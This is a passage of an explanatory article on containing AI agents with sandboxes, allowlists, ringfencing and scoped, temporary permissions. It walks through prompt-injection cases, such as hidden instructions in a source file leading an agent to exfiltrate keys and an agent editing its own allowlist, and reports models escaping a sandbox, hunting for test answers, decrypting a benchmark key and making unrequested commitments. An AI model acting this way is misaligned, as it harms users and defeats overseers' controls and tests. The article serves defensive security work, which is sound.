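# Application containment and ringfencing for AI agents: keeping approved tools from being chained into prohibited actions

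## What containment means for an AI agent, and why permitted tools can add up to a forbidden action

Containment, for an AI agent, means using technical controls to limit what the agent can read, change, run or contact while it works. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell for running commands, a browser, a mail account or a connected database. People ask it for a result and it chooses the steps as it goes, so nobody can review them beforehand as they could a finished program. An organisation that wants to use agents on real files and accounts therefore has to limit in advance the damage they could do.

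The tools are also very general. A developer's agent needs to run programs, open files and use the network, and few security teams would object to any one of these. Together, they let the agent copy a password file to a stranger's server. Most containment work goes into stopping agents from using permitted steps to reach a result their owner has forbidden.

### How an agent acts

The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness connects it to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which the tools run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and in similar programs. When an event arrives, usually a message from the user, the harness builds a prompt from the session's history, any stored memory and the descriptions of the available tools. The model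 responds with a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. The harness parses the request, runs the tool and appends the output to a growing list of messages, and the model reads the whole list before producing its next request. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the cycle reaches a fixed number of steps. In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, so the agent calls a weather service, reads the reply and writes a file.

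Every action in this cycle passes through software other than the model, so engineers can add checks there. However, the output of each tool goes into the same list as the user's instructions. If a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of the OpenClaw type and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

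*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why forbidding models to take any instruction from what they read would rule out too much useful behaviour. An agent asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker may find that the entry depends on another and summarise both, which the user will welcome. A tool's documentation is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The paper compares the situation to dynamic code loading, where a running program fetches further code and executes it. Web browsers made that tolerable by recording where each script came from and isolating scripts from one another. According to the paper, agents have no reliable equivalent of either measure.

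### What may run, and what it may do once it runs

An agent's boundary is the enforced limit on what its processes can read, change, run or contact. A sandbox is an execution environment that enforces a boundary. Engineers build one from operating-system rules, a container or a virtual machine. Egress is network traffic leaving the boundary. An allowlist specifies what is permitted, and everything else is refused. Telling the agent in its prompt to stay out of a directory does not create a boundary, because nothing enforces the instruction.

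Suppose a coding agent must fix a bug in a parser in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read and write the repository and to run git, Python and the project's tests. It is also allowed to contact two hosts, a package mirror from which it installs libraries and the code host where the team keeps the shared copy of the repository. It is not allowed to read the credentials in the developer's home directory, contact any other host, or merge its change to production.

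A containment policy must specify both whether each program may run and what it may do while running. Pomaranski's *Applying ThreatLocker to agentic AI tools* describes how the security company ThreatLocker separates these controls in its products. Allowlisting determines which executables may run, including those that an agent starts. Ringfencing, the company's product term, controls which other programs an approved program may interact with, which data it may use and where on the internet it may connect.

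Approving Python places almost no limit on what it can do, because it executes whatever code it receives, whereas a word processor does one kind of thing. Pomaranski's policy for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore approves Git, Python, Node.js and several other developer tools, but bars access to monitored files apart from stated exceptions, such as the agent's own configuration directory, and limits internet access to a list of domains. This is a vendor's description of its own product, so it is good evidence of what such a policy contains but no evidence of how well the policy holds under attack.

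Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, which asked for the user's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places but let one network diagnostic run without asking. Instructions hidden in a source file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through the diagnostic's ordinary network lookups. The program looked harmless by name, but its arguments were not restricted. The researchers propose limiting those arguments to domains that the user trusts or has approved, which amounts to ringfencing.

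### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Programmers worked through much of this on the shared computers of the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives data to a service program that someone else owns. Even if the customer denies the service access to everything except its inputs, the service may pass those inputs to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem, and he listed the ways the data could leak that he could think of. The service might store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can open, or send a message to another process. It might also encode the data in the bill, or vary its load on the machine so that a program running alongside could read a signal in the slowdown.

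Lampson's first rule, total isolation, bars a confined program from calling any other program. This is enough to confine the program, but he conceded that it is impractical. His second rule, transitivity, carries over to agents: when a confined program calls another program, that program must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. In the parser job, a limit on the agent does little unless it also binds git, Python, the test runner and every library the tests load. Cascading permissions are limits of this kind. They pass from a program to every program it starts or asks to act. The exemption for trusted programs is harder to handle than it looks. Lampson had in mind the operating system's supervisor, which nobody can confine, and he warned that the paths by which it can leak are subtle and obscure. An agent's harness is in a similar position, as is any service with its own account.

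Lampson also noticed that a service that computes a wrong answer leaves the customer with evidence, but a leak generally leaves none. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, similarly observes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principles engineers still use to judge a boundary. Least privilege means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit after one. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that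 save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. They also argued for allowlists, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through that nobody may notice in normal use.

Recent failures still fit these old principles. Christodorescu and colleagues checked 11 published attacks on agentic systems against the classical principles. On their reading, all 11 involved a failure of secure information flow (data or instructions travelled where they should not have), and six also violated least privilege. They see one difficulty in applying least privilege to agents. The developer of an ordinary application knows its purpose and can fix its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent receives its task as a written instruction,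 and the next instruction may change that task.

The remaining idea concerns programs that act for others. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write files there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

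No line of the compiler's code was wrong, and Hardy shows that the obvious patches fail. The compiler could not refuse all names in the system directory, because some callers were allowed to write there. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and its caller's permissions, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both designates a file and authorises its use. The caller would supply a token for the output file, and a caller without access to the billing file would have no token for that file. Agents work with many potential confused deputies. For example, an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol,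 often holds a login that the agent's user does not have.

In the parser job, the agent's reach, meaning everything it can affect directly or through the programs and services it can use, is wider than its permissions. The ban on reading credentials may bind only the agent's file-reading tool, while Python runs with all the developer's rights. A test, or a library newly downloaded from the mirror, can then open the home directory and put the secret in the test output, even though the agent never opened the file. The team can fix this by applying the file rule to every process that descends from the agent. The ban on other hosts can fail without a forbidden connection, because the code host also stores strangers' repositories and the mirror may fetch packages from the wider internet at the agent's request. The team therefore has to limit which accounts and functions the agent can use at each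 approved host. Production can be changed the way Hardy's billing file was, through another program's authority. The agent can write to the repository, which may contain the instructions for the team's build automation. If the automation has authority to merge, the agent can edit those instructions and so cause a merge it isn't allowed to make itself. The team can prevent this by keeping the instructions outside the agent's write access and requiring a separate approval for the merge.

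### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into three categories. The first is user misuse, where a user directs the agent, out of malice or carelessness, to do something harmful, such as bypassing an annoying check. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is external attack, which covers prompt injection and conventional attacks on the harness and the software around it.

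Misbehaviour is the least familiar of these. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised the benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. It infers that better models are not necessarily safer, because they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes to their goals around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic supports this with incidents rather than rates, so it is best read as the considered view of a developer that has observed such behaviour.

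A boundary works without anyone having to know what might cause a failure. If the credentials never enter the sandbox, nothing inside can send them out, whether the cause is a careless developer, an inventive model or a stranger's bug report. Anthropic distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and containment limits the damage. Training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every permission an agent gains.

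### Why the limit must sit outside the model

Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain actions, instructs them in the prompt, and has a second model screen what they do. It considers these measures strong but still designs the agent's environment first, and an exercise from February 2026 shows why. One of its researchers sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

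The figure measures the result of one well-made prompt, not how Claude Code behaves in general, but the reason for the failure applies widely. The model's defences use the user's intent as their reference point, and the user entered this instruction, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An egress rule that blocks the unknown address stops the theft regardless of intent, as does a file rule that blocks access to the credentials.

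Models do far better when the instruction comes from a web page or a file. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier results. An increase like this is expected from repetition alone, since an attacker with a 0.1% chance on each of 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Anyone who can file bug reports against a public project can try as often as they like.

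Newer models have improved on this, though how much depends on the attacker and the setting. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from another Gray Swan benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.7. Attacks on Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives the same OpenAI model a failure rate of 0.05% against direct injections by GPT-Red, an attacking model built by OpenAI. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the lower figure shows resistance to attacks of a kind the model was trained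 on.

The setting matters about as much. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with added safeguards, compared with 0.5% for the same model on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most favourable result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. But by the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero successful attacks in 129 independent trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and the scenarios cover only browsers.

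Open competitions have produced worse results, though on somewhat older models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families, which suggests that the weakness comes from how such models follow instructions rather than from one developer's training.

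Even a model that very rarely fails is not a security boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it to a processor feature that stops a computer from executing data as code, but works only with some probability. Nobody could build a memory defence on such a feature, because attackers would search for the inputs on which it fails. Rules written in the prompt are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model enforces them, so later text in the context can override them. Human approval does not solve the problem either, because users approve roughly 93% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows them.

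The model's own defences are still useful. A file rule that lets the agent edit the parser allows bad edits as well as good ones, so some judgement has to operate inside the boundary. Anthropic's automatic screening of Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviour before it takes effect, and the boundary is meant to contain the rest.

The boundary's settings must also be outside the agent's control. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that had write access to its own configuration file. Injected instructions led the agent to add commands to the allowlist in that file, and the commands then ran on the developer's machine without further approval. The fix is to make such files read-only from inside the sandbox and require a person's approval for any change.

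## Deciding what the job needs, for how long, and who may grant more

A boundary enforces whatever limits its owner has chosen, including bad ones. Before building one for the parser job, the team must decide which files, programs, destinations and credentials the agent needs, when it needs them, and who decides on its requests for more.

### From a task to a policy

The team starts by defining the task as narrowly as it can. A policy writer can work out what to allow from "Fix the parser's handling of empty fields and open a draft pull request", whereas "Look after the repository" would justify almost any permission. (A draft pull request proposes a change that is not yet ready to merge.) Narrow requests also seem to leave less room for prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates such attacks, groups banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Attacks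 on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time in the most open group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% where the user had specified the task fully. The groups are small, and open tasks may be easier to attack for other reasons, but the benchmark's other suites generally showed the same order.

Next, the team lists the files the job must read, the files it must change, the programs it must run, the destinations it must contact and the credentials it must use. The policy blocks anything not on these lists. Credentials need their own list because each one grants permissions on other systems. By default, a sandbox often inherits everything in the developer's environment, including credentials. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding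 only those the task requires.

The first version of the lists will probably be wrong, and monitor-only mode can show where. In this mode the software records each action that the policy would refuse but lets it proceed. Pomaranski recommends deploying ThreatLocker's policies this way, letting the tools run normally for a time, and then reviewing the log for programs that enforcement would block. The organisation then adds its own rules and switches enforcement on. The programs missing from the lists are usually specific to one project, such as a development server or a code checker. Their locations differ from one developer to the next, so a general policy cannot include them without becoming too permissive.

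Monitor-only mode doesn't block anything, so the team should try the job on a copy of the repository with no real credentials. Anthropic similarly suggests running unreviewed connectors against fake data first. The trial should also include occasional steps, such as upgrading a library. Otherwise the policy will block them weeks later, when somebody in a hurry may grant far more access than they need.

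A log entry shows that a program used some access, or tried to. The reviewer still has to establish whether the job needed it. If a test opened a file in the developer's home directory, the team could allow the read, but it could also refuse the read and see whether the test still passes. After this review, the policy for the parser job might look like this:

| Resource | What the agent may do | For how long | What it may not do |
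|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Read all files; edit the parser and its tests | Whole job | Edit the build automation's instructions, the security tests or the agent's own settings |
| Other files | Read the Python installation and system libraries; write to one temporary directory | Whole job | Read the developer's home directory; write anywhere else |
| Programs | Run git, Python and the test runner | Whole job | Run other programs |
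| Package installer and mirror | Install libraries from the project's approved list | Install step | Install from any other source; contact the mirror during tests |
| Code host | Fetch this repository; push one new branch; open a draft pull request | Fetch at the start, push at the end | Use any other repository or account |
| Credentials | Use one token that covers only those code-host actions | Until the pull request is open | Use the developer's own keys |
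| Production | Nothing | Never | Merge or deploy; a person decides |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes almost the same job, in which the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved library and disable a security test. Under the policy above, the installer rule blocks the library and the file rule blocks the edit. The installer rule follows NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which recommends installing packages only from validated repositories, since a malicious package can run its own code during installation. The agent can still weaken the parser's ordinary tests, because fixing the bug may require changing them, so a reviewer has to catch that.

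### Written, learned and generated policies

The main advantage of a hand-written policy like the table above is that somebody can explain every line. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) objects that no policy author can foresee every situation, so a fixed rule will refuse too much in some and allow too much in others. *aiAuthZ* (2026) gives an example of refusing too much. It gave a banking agent a strict list of known payees and tested two recent models on 20 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models already resisted the attacks without the list, so in this small test it blocked some useful work without preventing any theft.

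Handwritten policies also allow too much, sometimes because a rule is looser than the sentence it came from. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles an organisation's written policy into checks on each tool call. In its travel tests, one malicious calendar entry got through with both agent models because the compiled check was looser than the policy clause it enforced. In another case, the agent emailed passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. On the banking tasks, the checks allowed some attackers' payments because they went to known payees. Reviewers therefore need to compare the rules with the written policy and ask what harm the policy itself would permit.

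A team can instead learn its policy from observed use. ThreatLocker's learning mode helps discover what a tool runs during deployment, including project-specific programs that policy authors forget. But agents often use more than they need, and a learned policy treats the excess as a requirement. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents doing more than they had asked while staying inside the allowed workspace. If an agent follows an injected instruction during the learning period, the resulting policy could even allow the attacker's action as part of the job.

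Past approvals are no better as a record of need. The same study warns that people may approve requests repeatedly because of fatigue or deadline pressure, so repeated approval should not be read as a preference. Observed use is a good source of candidate rules if a person decides which to keep.

In the newest approach, a language model writes the policy from the user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations have long granted permissions by role because nobody could set them again for every task an employee took on. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns it. But the model must interpret the request, and may have to read untrusted text to do so.

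Conseca, a system by Google researchers Tsai and Bagdasarian, keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. That model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's name and the date. It writes a rule for each tool, with a human-readable reason, and ordinary software enforces the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the example policy lets the user Alice send messages only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject, and it refuses all deletions. Instructions injected into an email cannot alter these rules because the policy model never reads the emails.

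This separation limits Conseca when the job depends on information the policy model isn't given. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the policy model has to predict those tasks without the email. Choosing which context to trust is also difficult. The prototype treated email addresses and the names of files and directories as trusted, although Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an address could contain malicious instructions. In the parser job, strangers choose the file names inside each library the agent installs, so the team should not treat those names as trusted.

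The researchers tested the prototype on 20 office and file-management tasks, averaging the results over five trials. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy and none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. With Conseca it completed 12.0, about as many as the 12.2 it completed under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. The evidence on security is thinner. The researchers planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, a request broad enough to include the planted one.

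*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets untrusted text influence the policy but restricts what it can change. A model writes an initial policy from the request and the list of tools, then proposes updates as the agent learns more. Each policy consists of rules over tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a proposed policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows nothing that P blocks. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Every other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, makes the comparison without a language model by checking for any call that P′ allows and P blocks.

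In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account and post to it. This is an expansion, so someone must approve it. Once the agent has found the account's name, the model restricts posting to that account. This is a narrowing, so it takes effect at once. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

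On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Both experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, to run the agent and write the policies. The approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates come from the quality of the policies and not from the approval step.

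With the initial policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, and no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few requests to read. The AgentDojo experiment allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so it provides little evidence on whether a generated policy would stop an agent from reading too much. Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

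*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites an empirical study which found that policies generated by leading models left out permissions the job needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Such policies are harder to correct with a better prompt than ones that err consistently towards caution or generosity. Even a sound policy may fail if each call is checked separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hijacked agent under Conseca could choose a series of harmless-looking actions that together cause harm, which is a reason to add rules over sequences of calls.

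For most teams, it makes sense to write the outer limits by hand and let a model narrow them for each task. Progent supports this with fixed policies whose prohibitions a generated policy cannot override. In the parser job, a person would write the rules that ban merging and access to the home directory, and a model could then restrict the agent to the parser's own files. A mistake by the model would still cause some harm, but it could not expose the developer's keys.

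### How much harm the policy still allows

Two policies may each grant only what the job needs and still carry very different risks. OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing them. The reachable surface includes the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system must make another decision.

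What an agent can reach can differ from what it can complete. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is large because it reads sensitive records and prepares messages for outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can complete by that route, but the agent has still read the records, and they may leave by another permitted path. Approving messages is therefore no substitute for limiting which records the agent can open.

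For the parser job, the reachable surface is the whole private repository, the mirror during installation, the permitted functions of the code host, and anything those services do in response. The effective blast radius includes a bad or malicious change on the new branch, wasted computing time, and exposure of the source code to anyone who can read that branch. It should exclude the developer's keys and the team's other repositories. The maximum completed effect depends on what happens when a branch arrives, which the team has to check. It appears to be a draft pull request, since a person must approve the merge, unless the build automation immediately runs the new code with access to the company's secrets. In that case, the effect is whatever the code does with those secrets, and this happens before any reviewer opens the pull request. The team can reduce it by withholding secrets from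 builds of unreviewed branches.

These measures also catch cases where every permission is correct but the action is still wrong. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are permitted, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

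Security practitioners call this problem excessive agency. According to Pomaranski, it appears in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP. The matching principle is least agency, which he defines as granting an agent only the permissions and capabilities its task requires. He credits the phrase to Anthropic, whose *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) also calls for permissions scoped to each task. In practice, the principle extends least privilege from what an agent can access to the decisions it can make alone. The invoice agent needs access to the payment system, but it should not be able to enter a new commitment without approval.

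### Taking access away when a step ends

Installing libraries requires the network, but running the parser's tests does not. If access to the mirror lasts for the whole job, code from a newly installed library can use that connection while the tests run. The team can prevent this by installing the libraries in a separate step and then running the tests in an environment with no network. If a test fails because a library is missing, the agent can ask for another installation step.

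Removing the permission from the policy may not be enough, because a process left over from the installation might still hold an open connection. OpenAI notes that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, and that stopping a task may not invalidate a token another service has already received. The harness therefore has to end the old processes as well as change the rules for new ones. NVIDIA advises revoking a task's token as soon as the task is complete and regularly destroying or rebuilding the sandbox, since a long-running one accumulates credentials and code from earlier jobs.

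*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when temporary access outlasts its purpose. It presents Portico, a system that sits between a coding agent and its tools. A written contract sets out what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each temporary grant and what it may never do. In the main example, an agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second. At first it can use only the first file and its tests. It then requests the second file, and because the contract allows that request, Portico issues temporary handles for reading and writing it. A handle is a token tied to one resource, one kind of action and one grant. When the tests pass, Portico cancels the handles and refuses any later attempt to use them. The agent may remember the file's name, but it needs a new grant to open the file again.

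The agent cannot end or prolong a grant by saying that it has finished. Portico accepts only events from sources it trusts, such as a test it launched, a signal from the software managing the workflow, or an instruction from an authenticated person. In the parser job, the harness would close access to the mirror when it observed the installer exit.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with three common arrangements, mainly using the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. The tests included 17 scenarios that placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach, and 37 tasks that mostly needed temporary access beyond the starting scope.

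| Arrangement | Runs with a violation (tempting resources) | Tasks completed (temporary access) | Runs that stayed in scope (temporary access) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% | 91% |
| Portico, starting access only | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Portico with temporary grants | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look, because the same contract defined both what Portico should block and what the scorer should count as a violation. The completion rates are more informative. A tight starting scope alone stopped most of the work, and temporary grants recovered most of what it had stopped.

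Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of ending a grant by building a version of Portico that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs and stayed within scope. When the agent tried to use the old access afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases covering file changes, git changes and network connections, Portico blocked every late action and the other version executed every one. A system that never cancels permission will accept an old one, so these results confirm that the mechanism works. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that they do not show how often an agent would misuse leftover access.

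Cancelling access can also keep agents from finishing their work. In supplementary runs on real repositories, agents completed 31 of 42 jobs under Portico and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or gave no way to ask again, and some models failed to request a new grant when they needed one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which may decide whether a team uses such a system. For the parser job, it makes sense to begin by cancelling early only the few permissions whose late use would do real damage, the network and the code-host token, and to leave read access to the source code in place throughout.

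### Who may approve an exception

Some requests outside the policy are legitimate. The parser fix may need a library that is not on the approved list, and the agent has to be able to ask for it. The agent should not be able to approve its own request, and nothing it reads should be able to trigger approval. NVIDIA describes a common flaw in agent systems where the agent or untrusted data can influence the decision to authorise an action.

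Another option is to ask the user, but users get a great many requests. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read without approval but needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved roughly 93% of requests, and Anthropic observed that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well have been harmless.

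Other studies support this interpretation. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. In one of these cases, the agent asked permission to run a Python set-up script. The command looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

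The most effective remedy so far is to stop asking about actions that the boundary already makes safe. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox that allowed reading, limited writing to the workspace and blocked the network by default. An unlimited "always allow" setting would also reduce prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it silently widens what the agent may do, whereas a sandbox keeps that fixed if it is configured correctly.

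Automated approval can handle some of what remains. Claude Code's auto mode screens actions and approves the safer ones without asking. It reportedly catches about 83% of overeager actions, so it misses about one in six. If an agent attempted five such actions and the misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got through. That risk may be acceptable for an unnecessary edit to a branch, which the team can reverse, but it is far too high for a payment or a deletion in production. Similarly, 14 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* said they would leave approval to a model only for low-stakes tasks.

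Many tools try to reduce prompts further by remembering the user's answers. NVIDIA's red team argues that approvals should never be stored for actions that would break the sandbox's default restrictions. Its example is a file of commands that the developer's shell runs whenever it starts. A user may have a good reason to let the agent edit that file once, but if the tool remembers the approval and applies it to every future edit, an attacker who later hijacks the agent can add malicious code to the file without triggering a prompt.

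Requiring fresh approval for every action would bring the fatigue back, so NVIDIA combines the rule with four tiers. First, the organisation bans access to its most critical files, and no user can override the ban. Second, the agent works freely in its workspace, except on configuration files. Third, administrators allow a few specific operations that particular functions need. Fourth, everything else is refused unless the user approves that instance. In the parser job, adding an unlisted library would belong in the fourth tier and reading the developer's keys in the first.

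Reusing some approvals can be reasonable. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system that lets users approve an action within stated limits and reuses that consent only for calls within those limits. Reused consent covered 41.9% of tool calls in its user study. Participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary prompts. The disagreement with NVIDIA is smaller than it seems if a stored approval states the resource, the action and the event that ends it, because the approval then works like one of Portico's temporary grants. Permission to install one named library during the current job meets that standard, unlike permission to "use the installer". NVIDIA's stricter rule is still safer for an action that would break the sandbox's isolation, since a single misuse could disable every other limit.

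The person who answers an approval prompt also needs to understand it. A developer can usually judge a shell command, but many office workers cannot. Anthropic concludes that when approving an action takes expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a limit with no exceptions. A prompt would make these users responsible for the decision without giving them real control over it.

Human approval is most valuable for acts that nobody can reverse. A reviewer who notices a mistaken payment an hour later, for example, may be unable to recover the money. OpenAI recommends that organisations identify such acts in advance, including changes to production, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. It also recommends defining the limit, the required approval and the means of recovery for each, and prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. *Let the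 Agent Do It?* draws on its participants' accounts to suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

Even so, approval covers only what the prompt describes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval systems with simulated approvers. Flooding the approver always succeeded when an attacker could send unlimited requests, and it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials under most designs when requests were limited. On 97 ordinary tasks, the systems averaged 0.75 prompts per task and wrongly blocked none. Simulated approvers do not get tired as people do, so these rates may not apply to human reviewers. But an average below one prompt per task suggests that an organisation can reserve its reviewers' attention for serious decisions.

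For the parser job, that decision is whether to merge the change. The prompt should show the changed files, any tests the agent altered or removed, any new libraries and the branch that will receive the change, because "Allow git?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. The approval should apply only to that exact version of the code, so the reviewer has to approve again if the agent pushes another edit.

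## Choosing where the boundary sits and how strong it must be

The policy for the parser job has no effect until software enforces it on every process the agent starts. Most enforcement relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel can refuse any request the policy forbids. But the kernel also controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a flaw in it may escape every rule it enforces.

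Engineers can confine an agent with rules on its processes, a container, a user-space kernel or a virtual machine. These options differ mainly in how much access the agent's programs still have to the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. A boundary that exposes less of the kernel usually slows programs down more, uses more memory or works with fewer programs.

### Four kinds of boundary

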